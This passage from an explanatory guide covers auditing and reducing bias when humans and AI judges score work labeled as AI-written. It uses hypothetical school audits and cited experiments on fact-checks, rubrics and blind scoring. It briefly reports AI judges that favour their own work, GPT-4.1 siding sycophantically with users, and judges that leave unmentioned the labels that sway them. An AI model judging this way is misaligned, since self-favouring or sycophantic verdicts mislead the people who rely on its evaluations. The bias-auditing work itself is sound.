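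Newer models still react to labels. Chae and colleagues tested more recent judges than Nahar and colleagues did, and every one scored the same work higher when told the work was its own. The models in Leysen and colleagues' study also reacted, but only to statements that gave AI a large role.

None of these studies had 2026 models choose between closely matched texts labeled as human and AI work. Repeating the Queneau experiment with current judges, plain labels and less famous texts would test whether the bias has faded. Asking the same judges to score each text separately would show how much of the difference between audits comes from the method.

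## Finding the cause and reducing the effect

Suppose a school runs its first audit without the fact-checks or the line about its responsibility, and teachers give the 200 answers correctness scores that average 0.60 points lower under the AI label. The teachers may dislike AI, expect hidden errors, assume nobody made an effort, or object that nobody would be responsible for a mistake. The auditor can separate these causes by adding one piece of information at a time, always under both labels, and checking whether the gap in scores changes.

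### Adding one fact at a time

To test for suspicion of hidden errors, the auditor attaches a complete fact-check to every answer for a random half of the teachers. The results might look like this:

| | Human label | AI label | Attribution effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 5.4 | 4.8 | −0.60 |
| Answer with fact-check | 5.5 | 5.4 | −0.10 |

The fact-check raised scores under both labels, but by half a point more under the AI label. Most of the gap therefore came from teachers expecting errors that they couldn't rule out.

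This test needs more data than the first audit because it compares two uncertain effects. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the earlier example, the test can reliably detect a change of 0.34 points in the gap with 200 answers. It would need about 565 answers to detect a change of 0.20 points.

Teachers also have to believe the fact-check. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less even when they added that a human had reviewed the output, according to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Those experiments measured trust in the person rather than ratings of the work. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which an AI label made news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when readers also saw a list of the AI's sources. Teachers may find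 a list of sources they can inspect more convincing than a statement that someone checked the work.

Reviewers may have good reason to doubt work that has been only partly checked. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of how willing code reviewers were to accept changes that had passed automated tests. For changes that only reorganize code, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. Automated tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, so the reviewers could still reasonably suspect other errors. The question about AI-written changes also always came second and was worded differently, so the gap may overstate the effect of authorship.

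To test whether perceived effort explains the difference between labels, the auditor can add "People spent 30 minutes on this answer" under both. The sentence mentions people because readers could take "This answer took 30 minutes" to mean computing time, which isn't the effort they care about. Lim and colleagues found that an AI label lowered perceived effort, but they didn't test whether stating equal effort would remove the difference.

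For accountability, the extra line could be "Ms. Reed, the head of science, is responsible for any mistakes in this answer." In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, and 29.3% chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code. Butler and colleagues suggest that the Microsoft engineers in their experiment showed no AI penalty partly because a human author remained accountable. They couldn't test this because every code change had a human author. Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, argue that people trust a person who uses AI less than an AI working alone because they can't tell what the person did and what the AI did.

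Naming Ms. Reed may also make teachers expect fewer errors, because she has a reason to check the facts. The auditor can rule this out by repeating the test with a fact-check on every answer. If her name still narrows the gap, responsibility probably matters for its own sake.

### Checkable answers and expected errors

The auditor can also compare answers that teachers can check themselves, such as a calculation with every step shown, with answers that depend on outside facts. If teachers are inferring hidden errors, the gap should be close to zero for the calculations. But calculations differ from other answers in many ways, so it is safer to use the same answers throughout, give a random half of the teachers a reference sheet, and record whether they open it.

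Reviewers don't always penalize AI-labeled work when it is hard to check. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions labeled as human or AI work. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but the label had no detectable effect.

A more direct test is to ask teachers how many of 100 such answers from each source would contain a factual error, and to compare their estimates with the fact-checkers' counts. The counts should come from the original answers, before the auditor plants any errors. The counts are also uncertain, because if fact-checkers find errors in 10 of 100 AI answers, the 95% interval for the true error rate is about 6% to 17%.

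In the earlier example, a teacher's exaggerated estimate of AI errors accounted for 0.30 of her 0.60-point penalty. If other teachers are like her, telling a random half of them the real figures should shrink their gap to −0.30. If the gap doesn't change, they may not have believed the figures, or their stated beliefs may not have affected their scores.

Altay and Gilardi's participants generally didn't trust AI to write accurate news articles. But when they saw no labels, they rated ChatGPT's headlines as more accurate than the originals. This could be a sign that their distrust was mistaken, although a headline that seems accurate may not be.

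### What each cause predicts

The table shows the attribution effect the auditor should find if a single cause explains the whole gap.

| Cause of the −0.60 gap | Fact-check attached | Equal effort stated | Accountable person named | Real error rates given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of AI | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Accurate expectation of hidden errors | 0 | −0.60 | May shrink | −0.60 |
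| Exaggerated expectation of hidden errors | 0 | −0.60 | May shrink | Shrinks |
| Belief that AI work takes no effort | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Nobody to answer for mistakes | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |

Real results will usually mix these patterns. The pattern in the top row could also appear if teachers skipped the added information. The 40 answers with planted factual errors help detect this, because a teacher who reads the fact-checks should give those answers lower scores under both labels. Even then, an untested cause could be mistaken for dislike.

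The same additions work for AI judges and, attached to the response, for reward models.

A teacher who saw an answer under one label can't know what grade she would have given it under the other, so asking evaluators for their reasons, though quicker, can't reliably show whether the label affected their judgment. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review in which every programmer looked at the code authors' profile pictures but only 2% said they had. AI judges also rarely mention the labels that sway them.

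People may also report a general opinion instead of what influenced them. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 62% of participants thought AI labels would make them judge headlines as less true, and the answers didn't differ significantly between those who had seen AI labels and those who hadn't. Stated reasons are still useful for choosing which tests to run.

### Hiding the label

Hiding the label from evaluators prevents it from affecting their scores. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends asking an AI judge the same question with and without the source. The auditor can then use the version without the source for routine scoring. Some systems tell a model that the draft it is asked to improve is its own, which Chae and colleagues warn may distort its evaluation. A developer could leave that statement out.

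Hiding the label fails when something else reveals the source. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports experiments on race and gender in which two models wrote their own redacted prompts. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either one in these prompts, but it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time. Writing style can also reveal that a text came from an AI.

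Chae and colleagues used a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make the style of their research proposals more uniform. That would work poorly for the 200 answers, because rewriting can change an answer's clarity.

Hiding the label may also lower scores for human work instead of raising scores for AI work, as it would have for the flawed comments that Nahar and colleagues tested.

### Telling evaluators to ignore it

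Christian and Mazor also tested whether models could ignore what they had been told. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same case without those details. The table shows the average distance between the two answers on a log-odds scale, where a shift of 1 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

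| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. This can happen if an instruction makes a model answer "yes" more often to everyone. Similarly, an AI judge told to ignore authorship could close the gap by giving nearly every answer a 6.

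Instructions meant to reduce a bias can also reverse it. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favored men. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favored women. In a separate experiment on disputes between two people, it tended to side with the user, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user.

Both models are old, and neither experiment involved AI labels. But the cases show why an auditor should compare the scores for each answer with blind scores, not just look at the average gap.

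General instructions don't seem to work well on people either. In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to submit ways to reduce favoritism toward attractive people. Participants accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an honor society after seeing each applicant's grades, interview score, recommendation rating and photograph. The first round tested 30 methods on more than 11,000 people. There was no significant effect from telling participants to focus on the qualifications, giving them jury-style instructions, or warning them that they would have to justify a decision.

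The contest's rules didn't allow the instructions to mention attractiveness. An instruction to "ignore whether an AI wrote this" is more specific and might work better, but it could draw attention to a label that some teachers would have overlooked.

### A fixed rubric

The two most effective methods in the contest gave participants a decision rule and some practice. One rule was to accept anyone who met at least two of three conditions: a science grade average above 3.3, excellent recommendations and an interview score above 80. In the second round, this raised accuracy from 68% to 80% and removed most of the favoritism. It also reduced bias toward applicants from the participant's own political party. Rules that participants made up themselves had weaker or less consistent effects.

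A rubric also helped in a grading experiment described in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. David Quinn showed 1,549 teachers a second-grader's story about his weekend. The versions differed only in the brother's name, Dashawn or Connor, which suggested a Black or white author. On a vague scale, about 30% of teachers rated the "Dashawn" story at or above grade level, compared with 35% for "Connor". With a rubric that described how well a writer recounts an event, about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings.

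The rubric may not account for all of the reduction. Every teacher used it after the vague scale, it had four levels instead of seven, and it covered only how well the writer recounted an event, while the vague scale could cover anything from spelling to creativity. Quinn also used only one story.

An evenhanded rubric can still be bad. Two of the contest's rules reduced favoritism but made participants less accurate. If the school's rubric gave a point for each scientific term, it might treat both labels alike while rewarding wrong answers full of jargon. Evaluators can also misapply a clear rule, as some AI judges did with the lipogram.

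### Scoring before disclosure

Teachers could score each answer blind, lock in the score, and only then see the label saying who wrote it. They could then propose a second score if they gave a reason. This lets them use the label where it's relevant and lets the auditor see every change.

Teachers may revise their blind scores selectively. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side of a dispute was the user's. GPT-4.1 kept that verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. If teachers mostly lower AI-labeled scores and raise human-labeled ones, the gap will return in the second round. The school should keep both scores and use the blind one for clarity. The size of the revisions is only a rough measure of the label's effect, because people may be reluctant to abandon a score they have already given.

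### More judges or a correction

Averaging several judges reduces random error but not a bias they share. The University of Zurich suggests checking one model's results with another. But all four models in Germani and Spitale's study agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China, so checking one against another could easily have missed that bias.

Voting can make a shared bias worse. If five judges each independently pick the human-labeled text in 60% of close contests, the majority will pick it in 68% of them. A panel helps more if some judges favor AI work and others favor human work, but the auditor would have to measure each judge's bias for each kind of task.

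The school could instead add the estimated penalty back to every AI-labeled score. Girvan's *Post Hoc Interventions in Criminal Sentencing* examines this kind of statistical correction for possible ethnic bias in sentencing. The correction's weakness is that an average penalty may not apply to a particular case.

Suppose the attribution effect is −0.30 because 40 flawed answers each lose 1.5 points under the AI label and 160 sound answers lose nothing. Adding 0.30 to all 200 scores corrects the average, but leaves the sound answers 0.30 points too high and the flawed ones 1.20 points too low. Nahar and colleagues found this kind of pattern. A separate correction for flawed answers would work only if the school already knew which ones were flawed.

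A correction also assumes that the human-label scores are the right ones. If teachers are too generous to people, the school should lower those scores instead. If the school announces a bonus for AI work, some authors will falsely claim to have used AI.

### Disclosure rules and blind scoring

Hiding the label may seem to conflict with rules that require authors to disclose AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports such rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Twenty-one conferences refer to an Association for Computing Machinery policy that requires the disclosure to appear in the paper itself, where reviewers can see it.

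A conference can require authors to disclose AI use without showing the disclosure to reviewers while they score. It could collect the statement on a separate form, have an editor check it for violations, and publish it with the accepted paper so that readers still learn how the authors used AI. If an AI judge does the scoring, a script should also remove the statement from the file the judge reads. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. Separating disclosure from scoring would at least keep a similar loss of trust from affecting the score.

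Showing the statement makes sense when responsibility or origin is part of what reviewers are judging. A reviewer can't assess a study of patients without knowing whether an AI generated the patient data. The 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed considered disclosure most necessary for tasks such as generating synthetic data and proposing hypotheses, and less necessary for editing text. A label can also lead to better checking. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, in which telling participants that a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance.

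However, reviewers can often get the relevant fact without a general label. The origin of the data belongs in the methods section, and a form can name the person responsible for every paper, whether or not AI helped. Current statements are a poor substitute, since Mohapatra and Pruthi found no declaration of responsibility in 98% of the statements in EMNLP 2025 papers and 77% of those in ICLR 2026 submissions.

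When both the quality and the origin of the work matter, one reviewer can score clarity and importance blind while another reads the statement and checks the data. This takes more work, but it keeps doubts about the data from lowering the score for clarity.

### Testing the remedy

To find out whether a remedy works, the auditor repeats the matched-pair audit with new answers and randomly assigns teachers to the remedy or the usual procedure. With only a before-and-after comparison, the auditor could mistake a change in attitudes to AI for an effect of the remedy.

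The retest must measure accuracy as well as the gap. The auditor again plants errors in some answers and calculates how far the sound answers score above the flawed ones, averaged over both labels. Here are some possible results:

| Procedure | Attribution effect | Lead of sound answers over flawed ones | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | −0.60 | 1.5 points | There is a gap to reduce. |
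| New rubric | −0.05 | 1.6 points | The rubric works if the 90% interval for the effect lies within the school's limit of 0.20 points. |
| "Ignore the author" | −0.05 | 0.6 points | Teachers treat the labels alike but are worse at telling good answers from bad. |
| "Don't be unfair to AI" | +0.40 | 1.5 points | Teachers have overcorrected. |

When an auditor tries several remedies, the one that looks best may do so only by chance, so the auditor should test it again before adopting it. Roy and colleagues retested 11 of their 30 methods on new participants and kept only four for the later rounds.

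If the remedy is to hide the label, the auditor can't compare labels in the retest. Instead, separate readers can rate how much each unlabeled answer sounds like AI, as they did when the original items were prepared. The auditor then checks whether AI-sounding answers get lower scores than other answers with the same number of factual errors. When teachers score answers for clarity, the style itself may deserve a lower score, so the auditor can tell a random half of the teachers that people wrote every answer. If the AI-sounding answers score higher in that half than in the other, teachers have been guessing the source and marking those answers down for it.
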